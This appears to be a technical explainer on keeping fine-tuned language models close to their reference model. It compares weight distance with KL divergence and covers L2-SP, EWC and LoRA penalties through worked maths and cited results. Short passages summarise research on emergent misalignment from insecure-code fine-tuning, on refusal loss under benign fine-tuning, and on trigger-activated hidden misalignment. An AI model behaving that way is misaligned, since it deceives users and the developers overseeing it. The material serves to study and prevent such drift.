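# Anchoring fine-tuned models in parameter space versus output space

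## Two ways to measure how far fine-tuning has moved a model

Fine-tuning means further training a neural network that has already learned from a large, general body of data. For example, a developer might train a general-purpose language model on a few thousand worked examples of tax advice to improve the tax advice it gives. This training can also damage abilities the model already had. Several families of methods are designed to limit the damage by keeping the fine-tuned model close to its starting point. Any such method is called an anchor, and the frozen copy of the starting point is called the reference model.

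A developer can measure how close a fine-tuned model is to the original by comparing the numbers stored inside the two models, or by comparing the answers they give to the same text. Some anchoring methods use the first comparison and others use the second, and the two can give very different results.

### What fine-tuning changes

A language model uses billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, to compute a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next in a text. To generate an answer, a program draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The weights affect users only through these probabilities.

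Pretraining sets the weights by having the model predict the next token across an enormous amount of text. Fine-tuning then adjusts them, mostly in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies the answers and the training algorithm raises their probability. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule grades them, and the algorithm raises the probability of the good ones. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, give the two training losses, which in simpler notation are

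$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\ln p(y\mid x)\big], \qquad L_{\text{RL}} = -\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[A(x,y)\,\ln p(y\mid x)\big].$$

In these losses, *x* is a prompt, *y* is an answer, *p*(*y*|*x*) is the probability the model gives that answer, and *q* is the outside source of the supplied answers. The symbol 𝔼 is an average over the training prompts and over answers drawn from the source written beneath it. The advantage *A*(*x*, *y*) is the answer's score relative to other answers to the same prompt, so training lowers the probability of an answer that scores below the others. Apart from *A*, the losses differ only in where *y* comes from. RL uses on-policy data, which is text generated by the model being trained.

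Either kind of training can update every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) saves computing resources by freezing each original weight matrix and training an addition to it that has far fewer parameters. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) writes the addition as Δ*W* = (α/*r*)*BA*, where *B* is tall and thin, *A* is short and wide, *r* is the width they share and α is a fixed scaling constant. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and *r* = 32, the two factors have about 262,000 trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million. LoRA restricts the form of the change but not its size, so a LoRA model can still end up far from its reference by either measure.

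Forgetting is the loss of performance on abilities that the fine-tuning data did not cover. The same weights serve many abilities, and neither loss above includes a term for the old ones. A developer could in principle keep testing and retraining on everything the model knew, but Shenfeld and colleagues point out that for a large general model this list is vast or even unbounded. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that harmless, commonly used datasets can also weaken a model's safety training, even when the person doing the fine-tuning does not intend it. Staying close to a model with known good behaviour is a substitute for checking every behaviour separately.

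### Weight distance and KL divergence

To get the weight distance, put all the weights of the fine-tuned model into one long list θ and those of the reference model into a list θ₀, and take the L2 norm of the difference:

$$\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert_2=\sqrt{\sum_i(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2}.$$

Anyone with the two files can calculate this, without running either model.

The usual measure for outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions *P* and *Q* over the same possible answers,

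$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence is measured in nats, the unit used with the natural logarithm. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it depends on the order of *P* and *Q*. Forward KL is KL(reference ‖ fine-tuned), and reverse KL is KL(fine-tuned ‖ reference).

Take a request to which only two answers are possible. The reference model refuses with probability 0.9 and complies with probability 0.1. After fine-tuning, each has probability 0.5. Then

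- forward KL = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats;
- reverse KL = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats.

If the reference model refuses a request 90% of the time and the fine-tuned model always refuses, forward KL is infinite because the fine-tuned model never gives an answer that the reference model sometimes gave. Reverse KL is only 0.105. If the reference model never complies and the fine-tuned model complies half the time, reverse KL is infinite and forward KL is 0.693. Forward KL is therefore most sensitive to lost behaviour, and reverse KL to new behaviour.

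Real answers run to hundreds of tokens, so summing over every possible answer is infeasible. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert describes a practical way to estimate KL divergence by sampling answers from the distribution that comes first in the formula, scoring each answer under both models, and averaging the difference in log-probability. Sampling from the reference model therefore estimates forward KL, and sampling from the fine-tuned model estimates reverse KL.

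The figures so far are for a single prompt. Measuring the divergence between two models requires choosing a set of prompts and averaging over it. Suppose fine-tuning changed only the answers to one type of request, where forward KL is 0.368 as above. If half the prompts are of that type, the average is 0.184. If one in a thousand is, the average is 0.0004, and if none is, it is zero. All three are correct measurements of the same pair of models. Output distance therefore describes a difference in behaviour only relative to the chosen prompts, whereas weight distance needs no data and has one value for the pair, but does not measure how their behaviour differs. Using a KL penalty therefore also requires deciding which prompts to compute it on.

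### How the two distances come apart

A small example shows how loose the connection can be. Many networks contain a ReLU, a function that passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Multiplying its input by 10 multiplies its output by 10. So in a network with two layers of weights and a ReLU between them, one can multiply the first layer by 10 and divide the second by 10, and the network computes exactly what it did before:

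$$W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x)=\tfrac{1}{10}W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(10\,W_1x).$$

If two layers have one weight each, 2 in the first and 3 in the second, an input of 1 gives 2 × 3 = 6. Multiplying the first weight by 10 and dividing the second by 10 gives weights of 20 and 0.3, and the output is still 6. The weight distance is √(18² + 2.7²) ≈ 18.2, about five times the length of the original weight vector, but the KL divergence is zero on every prompt.

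Equal distances in weight space can also change the output by very different amounts. Adding 0.3 to the second weight raises the output from 6 to 6.6 in the original network, but from 6 to 12 in the rescaled one.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used this rescaling to criticise a theory about why networks generalise. Their version leaves out biases, the constants a layer adds to its sums. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) includes them, and scales up the first layer's biases too. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, catalogue other changes that leave a network's function intact, such as swapping two hidden units together with their connections.

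Modern language models can also be rescaled without changing their predictions. In a transformer, the standard architecture, attention scores depend on two matrices only through their product, so one can grow while the other shrinks. Kim lists similar pairs elsewhere in the architecture. Kim also rescaled trained models, including two sizes of GPT-2 and a Llama-style model with 1.1 billion parameters, and confirmed that their predictions did not change. The factors *B* and *A* in LoRA are another such pair, so a distance between LoRA factors means little, and a distance for LoRA should use the product *BA*.

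Ordinary fine-tuning takes small steps from θ₀, so it is unlikely to multiply a layer by 10 by accident. Kim examined eight public models and found that scales between 0.837 and 1.077 would balance their paired matrices, which is a mild mismatch. However, some tools that compress models for deployment rescale layers on purpose, and comparing the weights before and after that step would show a large move where behaviour had hardly changed. For fine-tuning itself, the example is mainly useful as a proof that no fixed rate converts weight distance into a change of behaviour. For small enough steps, the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small change in the weights changes the output probabilities, gives a local rate.

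In *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space*, Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018) made an early study of the gap between weight distance and output distance as networks train. They based their output distance on the average squared difference between two networks' outputs over a distribution of inputs, and found that a few hundred examples usually estimate it to within a few percent. More examples of the same kind sharpen the estimate but do not extend it to other kinds of input. They then compared the two distances at three scales during the training of a small image classifier.

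Changes in the weights and changes in the outputs turned out to be "nontrivially related". Early in training, a given change in the weights went with a large change in the outputs. The ratio of output change to weight change then fell, levelling off at about the time test error stopped improving. For most of training, larger weight changes from one pass through the data to the next tended to go with smaller output changes. In a separate test, three networks with different random starting weights began far apart in weight space and drifted further apart, but their functions were nearly the same at the start and changed in nearly the same way early in training.

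These were image networks trained from scratch, and the results for weight distance were better on one of the three scales. Distance from the initial weights, which is what an anchor controls, rose consistently with distance from the initial function, although the slope changed along the way. Weight distance from a fixed start may therefore be a usable guide within a single training run but a poor one across runs with different methods or settings.

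Benjamin and colleagues also tried output distance as an anchor. They trained a network on eight versions of a handwritten-digit task in sequence, each with the pixels shuffled differently, while a penalty discouraged changes to its outputs on 1,024 stored examples from earlier versions. The network forgot the first task less than one that retrained on such a store, and less than one with elastic weight consolidation, a penalty on changes to important weights. It did not outperform one with synaptic intelligence, another such penalty. The comparison somewhat favors the output penalty, because they tuned its strength by a search but took the settings for both weight penalties from the original publications.

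### Which model to stay close to

Both distances are measured from the reference model, so an anchor can preserve only what that model has. A model fresh from pretraining has broad knowledge but hasn't yet been trained to refuse dangerous requests. Suppose a company fine-tunes a safety-trained chat model and anchors it to the pretrained version. The refusals the chat model learned then count as distance, and the penalty pushes the model back toward the pretrained version, which lacks them. Lambert shows an RL run that starts directly from a pretrained model, OLMo-2-7B, and logs the KL to it. A low KL in that run would be evidence that the model retained its knowledge, but it wouldn't show whether the model is safe.

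The starting point can also affect how fine-tuning goes wrong. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained model and its chat version on the same insecure code. The pretrained model then gave harmful answers at a higher rate, though the researchers warn that the exact figures are hard to interpret because some answers were themselves insecure code.

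Anchoring a model to a good chat model also preserves the chat model's faults. A developer who fine-tunes in several rounds has to decide whether to keep the first reference model or replace it after each round. Replacing it can let many small changes add up to a large one.

### What there is to preserve, and how to measure it

Capabilities are the easiest to measure. Developers run standard benchmarks before and after fine-tuning and treat a drop in score as forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues used MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), HellaSwag and Winogrande (common sense), IFEval (following precise instructions), HumanEval (short programs) and TruthfulQA (resisting popular falsehoods). These benchmarks cover only some of what a model can do, so the loss of an ability they don't test may go unnoticed.

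Safety behaviour usually means refusal, and the standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. ASR alone does not show why it has risen. The model may no longer represent a request as harmful, or it may do so and comply anyway. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, all trained on harmless data. A simple classifier, fitted to the internal states of each original model and then frozen, still separated harmful from harmless requests in every fine-tuned version, including those that complied with most harmful requests. The internal state just before the answer begins had shifted, with harmful requests moving towards the harmless side.

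Values are harder to measure. The usual method comes from Betley and colleagues, who asked models eight open questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. They discarded incoherent answers and had GPT-4o score the rest for harm from 0 to 100. After they fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, it gave misaligned answers to these questions about 20% of the time, compared with none before. This broadly harmful behaviour after training on narrowly harmful data is called emergent misalignment.

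The same experiments show why ASR cannot replace a test of values. Models trained on insecure code mostly kept refusing openly harmful requests while giving malicious answers to innocent ones. Models trained to stop refusing complied with harmful requests but showed no comparable change elsewhere. Capabilities and values are harder to separate. Betley and colleagues treated a difference on TruthfulQA as a sign of misalignment, while Shenfeld and colleagues counted the same benchmark among prior capabilities.

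A single misalignment rate is also sensitive to the choice of questions, judge and cut-off scores (commonly below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence), as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) note in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. Their benchmark, EMERGE, instead uses 3,202 test items on eight behaviours, including deception, flattery and discrimination, and tracks capability, coherence and refusal separately. It scores each fine-tuned model against the instruction-tuned model it started from, so existing faults are not counted as effects of fine-tuning. Across eight models and thirteen datasets, models with nearly the same overall rate often had quite different profiles.

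Hidden drift is a change in behaviour that does not show on the tests the developer runs. For example, Betley and colleagues trained models that were misaligned only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a particular word. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites work in which several remedies for emergent misalignment removed it from general tests but left it intact on prompts that resembled the training data. There is no standard score for hidden drift, so investigators have to guess what might trigger the behaviour and test for that. A KL divergence over ordinary prompts can also miss it, because it covers only the prompts in the set. Any change in behaviour requires a change in the weights, so it must contribute to the weight distance, but the size of that distance does not show what changed.

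## Penalising changes to the weights with L2-SP and EWC

A weight penalty is an extra term in the training loss that grows as the model's weights move away from the reference model's weights. Training then balances learning the new task against staying close to them. The two best-known versions are L2-SP, which penalises changes to all weights equally, and elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to some weights more than others.

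### The case for a weight penalty

The most direct protection against forgetting is replay, which mixes examples of earlier tasks into the new training data. This is often impossible for language models because the pretraining data of most modern models is partly or wholly proprietary, as *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) points out. L2-SP needs only the starting weights. EWC also needs some old data, or a substitute for it, but only once, before fine-tuning begins.

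Weight penalties also need little computation. A KL penalty requires the reference model's probabilities for each prompt, whereas a weight penalty takes a few operations per weight. *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (Li, Grandvalet and Davoine, 2018) puts the extra arithmetic for L2-SP at less than 1% of a training step on a 101-layer image network. The main drawback is memory use, since L2-SP needs a second copy of the weights and EWC needs that copy plus one more number per weight.

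The third advantage is reach. An output penalty covers the prompts a developer chose, but a weight penalty limits the change on every prompt at once. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, let *K* be the fastest rate at which ln *p*(*y*|*x*) changes per unit of weight distance, anywhere on the straight line between the two models. Then

$$\big|\ln p_{\theta}(y\mid x)-\ln p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)\big|\;\le\;K\,\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert_2 .$$

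This holds even for a prompt with a hidden trigger that nobody thought to test. However, *K* varies from prompt to prompt, may be enormous, and is unknown for any large model. The inequality therefore guarantees that some distance is small enough to preserve a given behaviour, but not that a practical penalty keeps the weights within that distance.

### How L2-SP works

Developers often train with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights that pulls them towards zero. Zero is a reasonable target for a network that starts from random values. For a pretrained network it is an odd one, because the pull erases what the network has learned. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine recommended pulling towards the starting point instead, which is what "SP" stands for:

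$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta_S-\theta_{S,0}\rVert_2^2+\frac{\beta}{2}\lVert\theta_N\rVert_2^2 .$$

Here θ_S are the weights shared with the reference model, θ_N are the weights of any newly added layers, and the constants α and β set the strengths of the two penalties. For example, an image classifier trained on 1,000 kinds of object needs a new final layer to tell 120 dog breeds apart. That layer has no earlier values to preserve, so it gets ordinary weight decay. A language model usually keeps its output layer during fine-tuning, in which case the last term drops out.

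With plain gradient descent and a learning rate η, each step on the shared weights is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{new}}(\theta)-\eta\alpha\,(\theta-\theta_0).$$

If η is 0.01 and α is 0.1, every step removes 0.1% of the distance moved so far. Without further gradients from the new task, half the distance would disappear in about 700 steps. Most language-model training uses Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. The version in *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (2024) takes the Adam step first, then moves the result a small fraction of the way back to θ₀. This differs slightly from the original formula because it also shrinks the Adam step a little.

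The L2-SP penalty can also be read as a Gaussian prior on each weight, centred on its starting value with variance 1/α. The negative logarithm of this prior is (α/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² plus a constant. If *L*_new is the negative log-probability of the new data, minimising *L*_new plus the penalty finds the most probable weights given the prior and the data. Weight decay corresponds to the same prior centred on zero.

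Where the penalised weights end up depends on the curvature of the new task's loss. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine approximate that loss by a parabola around its own best weights θ\*. In a direction with curvature *h*, the compromise is

$$\tilde\theta=\frac{h\,\theta^*+\alpha\,\theta_0}{h+\alpha}.$$

A weight that starts at 2 and whose best value for the new task is 3 ends at 2.9 if *h* is nine times α, and at 2.1 if *h* is a ninth of α. So L2-SP lets a weight move most of the way to its new best value only when the move helps the new task a lot. The formula doesn't account for which weights the old abilities depend on.

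### What L2-SP achieved on image classifiers

Li, Grandvalet and Davoine started from networks trained on ImageNet (photographs of objects) or Places365 (photographs of scenes) and fine-tuned them on datasets with 30 to 100 training images per class. They compared weight decay, L2-SP, and a version of L2-SP that weights the penalty on each parameter by that parameter's Fisher information, as EWC does. To measure forgetting, they put the original final layer back on the fine-tuned network and tested it on the source task. Before fine-tuning, the networks scored 76.7% on ImageNet and 54.7% on Places365.

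| Target task | Target accuracy, weight decay | Target accuracy, L2-SP | Target accuracy, L2-SP with Fisher | Source points lost, weight decay | Source points lost, L2-SP | Source points lost, L2-SP with Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | 79.6% | 84.2% | 84.0% | 24.1 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Dog breeds | 81.4% | 85.1% | 85.1% | 14.1 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Caltech objects, 30 per class | 81.5% | 83.5% | 83.3% | 15.4 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
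| Caltech objects, 60 per class | 85.3% | 86.4% | 86.0% | 16.9 | 3.6 | 3.2 |

L2-SP improved performance on the new task and greatly reduced forgetting. The gain on Caltech was larger with 30 images per class than with 60, as one would expect if the starting weights make up for missing data. Fisher weighting did not raise target accuracy on any dataset and reduced forgetting by only a further 0.4 to 0.6 points, so most of the protection came from the unweighted penalty. The researchers recommended L2-SP as the standard baseline because it is simpler and no worse on the new task.

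All of these target tasks resemble the source tasks, and later work tried others. *Rethinking the Hyperparameters for Fine-tuning* (Li, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2020) compared weight decay and L2-SP on seven datasets, using the same hyperparameter search for both. The error on dog breeds was 16.8% with weight decay and 13.9% with L2-SP. On birds, cars and flowers, L2-SP lowered the error by about half a percentage point or less, and on aircraft it raised the error from 13.0% to 13.3%.

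They also questioned why L2-SP works. In networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, shrinking the weights makes each later step larger relative to them. L2-SP mostly avoids this shrinkage, unlike weight decay, so part of its benefit on familiar tasks could come from smaller relative steps. In the dog-breed runs, the L2-SP penalty grew sharply over the first few iterations and then levelled off. The network still did better after moving well away from its starting weights, which counts against the view that staying close to them was responsible.

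Plested, Shen and Gedeon (2021), in *Rethinking binary hyperparameters for deep transfer learning for image classification*, found a clearer split between datasets where L2-SP helped and those where it hurt. Compared with weight decay, L2-SP raised accuracy on Caltech objects from 83.7% to 84.5% and on textures from 77.3% to 78.3%, but lowered it on car models from 94.6% to 94.4% and on aircraft from 93.8% to 93.3%. The gain on textures is surprising because the texture pictures, which are labelled with adjectives, look unlike those in ImageNet.

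A better predictor was how well the pretrained features already fitted the task. A simple classifier on top of the frozen pretrained network beat a network trained from scratch on Caltech (83.4% against 67.2%) and on textures (74.6% against 66.8%). On cars it scored 64.2%, while training from scratch reached 92.7%. Pulling the weights back towards the pretrained model hinders learning when the new task needs features that model lacks. Applying L2-SP to only the earlier layers, and weight decay to the rest, recovered nearly all of the accuracy that L2-SP had lost on cars and slightly more than it had lost on aircraft.

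The harm in these experiments was small, and they all concern image classifiers. Keeping the weights close to their starting values also does not always preserve the property a developer wants. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) trained a language model to be less biased and then fine-tuned it on other tasks. L2-SP generally kept no more of the improvement than ordinary fine-tuning did.

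### Deriving EWC

EWC is an attempt to make the pull selective. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, derived it by looking for the weights that are most probable given both the old data *D*_A and the new data *D*_B. If the two datasets are independent once the weights are fixed, Bayes' rule gives

$$\ln p(\theta\mid D_A,D_B)=\ln p(D_B\mid\theta)+\ln p(\theta\mid D_A)+\text{constant}.$$

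The first term on the right is minus the loss on the new data. The second contains everything the old data implies about the weights, so a developer who had it would no longer need the old data. Nobody can compute this term exactly for a neural network, so EWC replaces it with a simpler approximation in three steps.

1. **Approximate the old-data term by a Gaussian.** Assume that training on the old data ended at the most probable weights, θ₀. The slope there is zero, so for a move *d* = θ − θ₀ the leading term is quadratic: −ln *p*(θ|*D*_A) ≈ constant + ½ *d*ᵀ*Hd*. The matrix *H* holds the second derivatives, which describe how sharply the function curves in each direction. Using this quadratic in place of the true function is the Laplace approximation.

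2. **Replace the curvature with the Fisher information.** Let *g* be the gradient of ln *p*(*y*|*x*) with respect to the weights, taken at θ₀. The Fisher matrix is the average of *gg*ᵀ over old prompts *x* and over answers *y* sampled from the reference model:

$$F=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[g\,g^{\top}\big].$$

Near a minimum of the old loss, the Fisher information used in EWC matches the loss's curvature per example. Computing it requires only first derivatives, and the resulting penalty is never negative for any change to the weights.

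3. **Keep only the diagonal.** For a model with 7 billion weights, the full matrix has 49 billion billion entries. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a full Fisher matrix as too expensive to estimate and store for large language models. The diagonal has one entry per weight.

The result is the EWC loss:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2 .$$

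Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a set of springs, stiffer for the weights that matter most to the old task. If every *F_i* equals 1, the formula reduces to L2-SP. If *L*_new is a sum over the new examples, then λ, taken strictly from the derivation, equals the number of old examples, but in practice developers tune it.

### The original experiments

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits in a series of tasks, each with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. With no penalty, accuracy on the first task fell as soon as training on the second began. Penalising changes to all weights equally preserved much more of the accuracy on the first task, but the network could not learn the second properly. EWC preserved accuracy on the first task while allowing the network to learn the second, and its error rate rose only modestly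 over a longer series of tasks. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed that EWC reduced forgetting on shuffled and rotated digits, but found that it slightly slowed the learning of new tasks.

The equal pull failed on shuffled pixels while L2-SP succeeded on photographs, probably because the weights had to move further in the shuffled-pixel task. A network that recognises objects is already close to one that recognises dog breeds, so a mild pull does little harm. Shuffling the pixels makes the early layers nearly useless for the next task, so a pull strong enough to protect the old task prevents the network from learning the new one. Penalising some weights more than others should therefore matter most when the penalty has to be strong.

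In a second experiment, one network learned ten Atari games by reinforcement learning, switching between them and sometimes returning to earlier ones. The researchers capped each game's score at 1, roughly human level, so the maximum total was 10. Without EWC the total stayed below 1, because learning each new game overwrote what the network had learned from the last. With EWC the network learned to play several games, though it scored lower than ten separate networks. The system also used other components, including a module that recognised the current game, a few parameters reserved for each game, and a short-term store of recent play.

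Kirkpatrick and colleagues then tested the Fisher estimates by adding random noise to the weights of a network trained on one game. Noise concentrated on the weights with low Fisher values did less damage than noise spread evenly, so the diagonal does carry information about importance. But noise confined to directions that should not have mattered at all, according to the Fisher estimate, did as much damage as the noise concentrated on low-Fisher weights. They concluded that the method is overconfident that certain weights are unimportant.

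### EWC as an approximate KL penalty

The Bayesian derivation assumes that θ₀ is a minimum of the old loss. A chat model trained with pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning is probably not at a minimum of the loss for any one of these stages. A second derivation avoids this assumption and connects EWC to output distance.

For one prompt, forward KL is the average of ln *p*_θ₀(*y*|*x*) − ln *p*_θ(*y*|*x*) over answers sampled from the reference model. For a small move *d*,

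$$\ln p_{\theta_0+d}(y\mid x)\approx\ln p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)+g^{\top}d+\tfrac12\,d^{\top}\big(\nabla^2\ln p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)\big)d .$$

The average of *g* over those answers is zero, because the probabilities always sum to 1 and so their changes cancel:

$$\sum_y p\,\nabla\ln p=\sum_y\nabla p=\nabla 1=0 .$$

Differentiating this identity once more shows that the average of −∇² ln *p* is the Fisher matrix for that prompt. Averaging over prompts leaves

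$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{reference}\,\|\,\text{fine-tuned})\approx\tfrac12\,d^{\top}F\,d .$$

Reverse KL has the same leading term, so the two directions differ noticeably only for larger changes to the weights. With the full Fisher matrix, the EWC penalty would be λ times the KL divergence, to second order. Standard EWC is a local, diagonal approximation to an output anchor, and it processes the old prompts once, in advance.

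Suppose a model has two weights and a diagonal Fisher matrix with entries 100 and 0.01. Moving the first weight by 0.1 produces a KL divergence from the original outputs of about ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 nats. Moving the second by 1 produces about ½ × 0.01 × 1² = 0.005 nats. L2-SP would penalise the second move a hundred times as heavily as the first, although the first changes the outputs a hundred times more. *MixSD* (2026) provides some evidence that this matters in language models, reporting that forgetting tracks the overlap between updates and high-Fisher weights better than it tracks the size of the updates.

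### Where the approximation fails

The quadratic formula is accurate only near θ₀. Suppose a single weight sets the log-odds that a model refuses a request, and the model refuses 90% of the time. The Fisher information is then 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If fine-tuning lowers the refusal rate to 89%, the formula gives 0.00051 nats and the true forward KL is 0.00052. If the rate drops to 50%, as in the earlier KL example, the formula gives 0.217 nats and the true forward KL is 0.368.

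The error is much worse for a behaviour the model performs almost always. At a refusal rate of 99.9%, the Fisher information is only about 0.001. The formula gives a penalty of 0.024 nats for a drop from there to 50%, but the true value is 0.685, nearly 30 times as much. A small change in the weight hardly affects refusal this reliable, so EWC treats the weight as unimportant, even though a large change would destroy the behaviour.

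A diagonal penalty ignores interactions between weights. In the earlier example of a tiny network that multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3, raising the first weight by 0.2 and lowering the second by 0.3 gives 2.2 × 2.7 = 5.94, almost the original 6. Raising both by the same amounts gives 2.2 × 3.3 = 7.26. The penalty is the same in both cases because it depends only on the squares of the changes. It can therefore prevent a harmless exchange between two weights, and it can underestimate the effect of many small changes that all push the output the same way. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes a compromise for image generators that keeps one dominant direction of the full matrix, including the interactions along it.

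EWC requires a choice of old data, which L2-SP avoids, because the Fisher matrix is an average over prompts. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) defines the matrix relative to a reference distribution that represents the abilities to be retained. If a weight matters only for prompts outside that distribution, its *F_i* is zero and EWC lets it move freely. Averaging also dilutes rare behaviours, as it does for KL divergence. The argument that a weight penalty constrains the model on every input at once therefore applies fully to L2-SP but not to EWC. Adding a small constant to every *F_i* restores some of that coverage and is equivalent to using both penalties together.

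According to *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025), the original EWC paper did not specify how to compute the Fisher information, and later papers rarely do. By definition, the computation uses answers sampled from the model. Many programs instead use the answers recorded in the dataset, which gives the "empirical Fisher". The most common method in continual learning is an even cruder approximation.

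Substituting the empirical Fisher for the true Fisher matters most for examples the model already gets right. If the model gives the correct answer to a two-choice question probability *p*, the true Fisher information with respect to that answer's log-odds is *p*(1 − *p*), while the empirical version is (1 − *p*)². Raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.99 reduces the true Fisher by a factor of about 25 and the empirical Fisher by a factor of 2,500. A penalty based on the empirical Fisher therefore mostly protects the examples the model still gets wrong, with almost no protection for what it has learned best. Raising λ cannot correct this, because λ scales all the examples equally.

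Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, identified this problem and proposed reversing the sign of the model's scores while computing the Fisher information, so that confident correct answers produce large gradients. They fine-tuned a vision-and-language model on four tasks in sequence. By the end, accuracy on the second task had fallen from 72.9% to 52.1% with ordinary EWC, and from 72.8% to 66.5% with their correction. The corrected version learned the new tasks as well as ordinary EWC did.

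Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, traced the problem to the size of each example's loss gradient and divided that size out, which works for any differentiable loss. The change raised accuracy on ImageNet-R (artistic renderings of ImageNet objects) by 2.0 points over ordinary EWC (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 3.1), with settings chosen on separate validation data. The benefit evidently varies a lot between setups, but both papers suggest that many published results for EWC understate what a well-implemented version can do.

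### Curvature penalties for LoRA

EWC needs less computation and memory with LoRA because only the small added matrices, *A* and *B*, can change. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) introduces LaLoRA, which applies the Laplace approximation to those matrices alone. Before fine-tuning, LaLoRA runs a few batches of stand-in data through the model and sums the squared gradients for each entry of *A* and *B*. During fine-tuning, a penalty pulls each entry back towards its initial value in proportion to that sum.

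LoRA conventionally starts *A* at random values and *B* at zero, so that the product *BA* adds nothing at first. While *B* is zero, changing *A* has no effect on the outputs, so the Fisher information for every entry of *A* is also zero and the penalty constrains only *B*. Once *B* has grown, changes to *A* do affect the outputs, but a penalty computed at the start does not account for them.

Sliwa and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They measured forgetting as the drop in average accuracy on WinoGrande, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, which test common sense and science. They also tried an unweighted L2 penalty on the same LoRA entries. For each method, they report one setting tuned for retention and one that prioritises learning, with results averaged over three runs.

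| Method | Accuracy on the three older tests | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, no penalty | 60.9% | 24.8% |
| LaLoRA, tuned for retention | 64.9% | 24.0% |
| L2, tuned for retention | 65.7% | 18.4% |
| LaLoRA, tuned for learning | 63.5% | 25.3% |
| L2, tuned for learning | 63.3% | 24.8% |

At the settings tuned for learning, the two penalties are indistinguishable, since GSM8K scores varied by one or two points between runs. At the settings tuned for retention, the L2 penalty preserved slightly more but lost 6.4 points in mathematics, while LaLoRA lost 0.8. As in the earlier results on images, knowing which weights matter helps little under a mild penalty but a good deal under a strong one.

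The stand-in data came from the same three benchmarks that measured forgetting, which made the test easier. Computing the Fisher information from WinoGrande or ARC-Challenge alone still reduced forgetting on all three, but the benchmarks test related abilities, so the experiment doesn't show whether such a penalty would protect translation, programming or refusals. One batch per benchmark worked nearly as well as two. Approximations that also include interactions between weights brought no improvement, which Sliwa and colleagues attribute partly to how they simplify when applied to low-rank matrices.

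*Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (2026) extends the idea to a long series of tasks. Its method, EWC-LoRA, merges the LoRA update into the main weights after each task and keeps one running diagonal Fisher matrix for all earlier tasks, so memory use does not grow with the number of tasks.

Outside developers still have to guess what can stand in for the pretraining data, but the company that pretrained the model has the real data. Sliwa and colleagues propose that companies publish a precomputed Laplace approximation alongside the weights, after a privacy review. This need not take much extra computation, because Adam already keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradients during training. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) found that EWC worked significantly better than an unweighted penalty, whether it used these recycled values or a separately computed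 Fisher.

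## Averaging weights after training with interpolation and model soups

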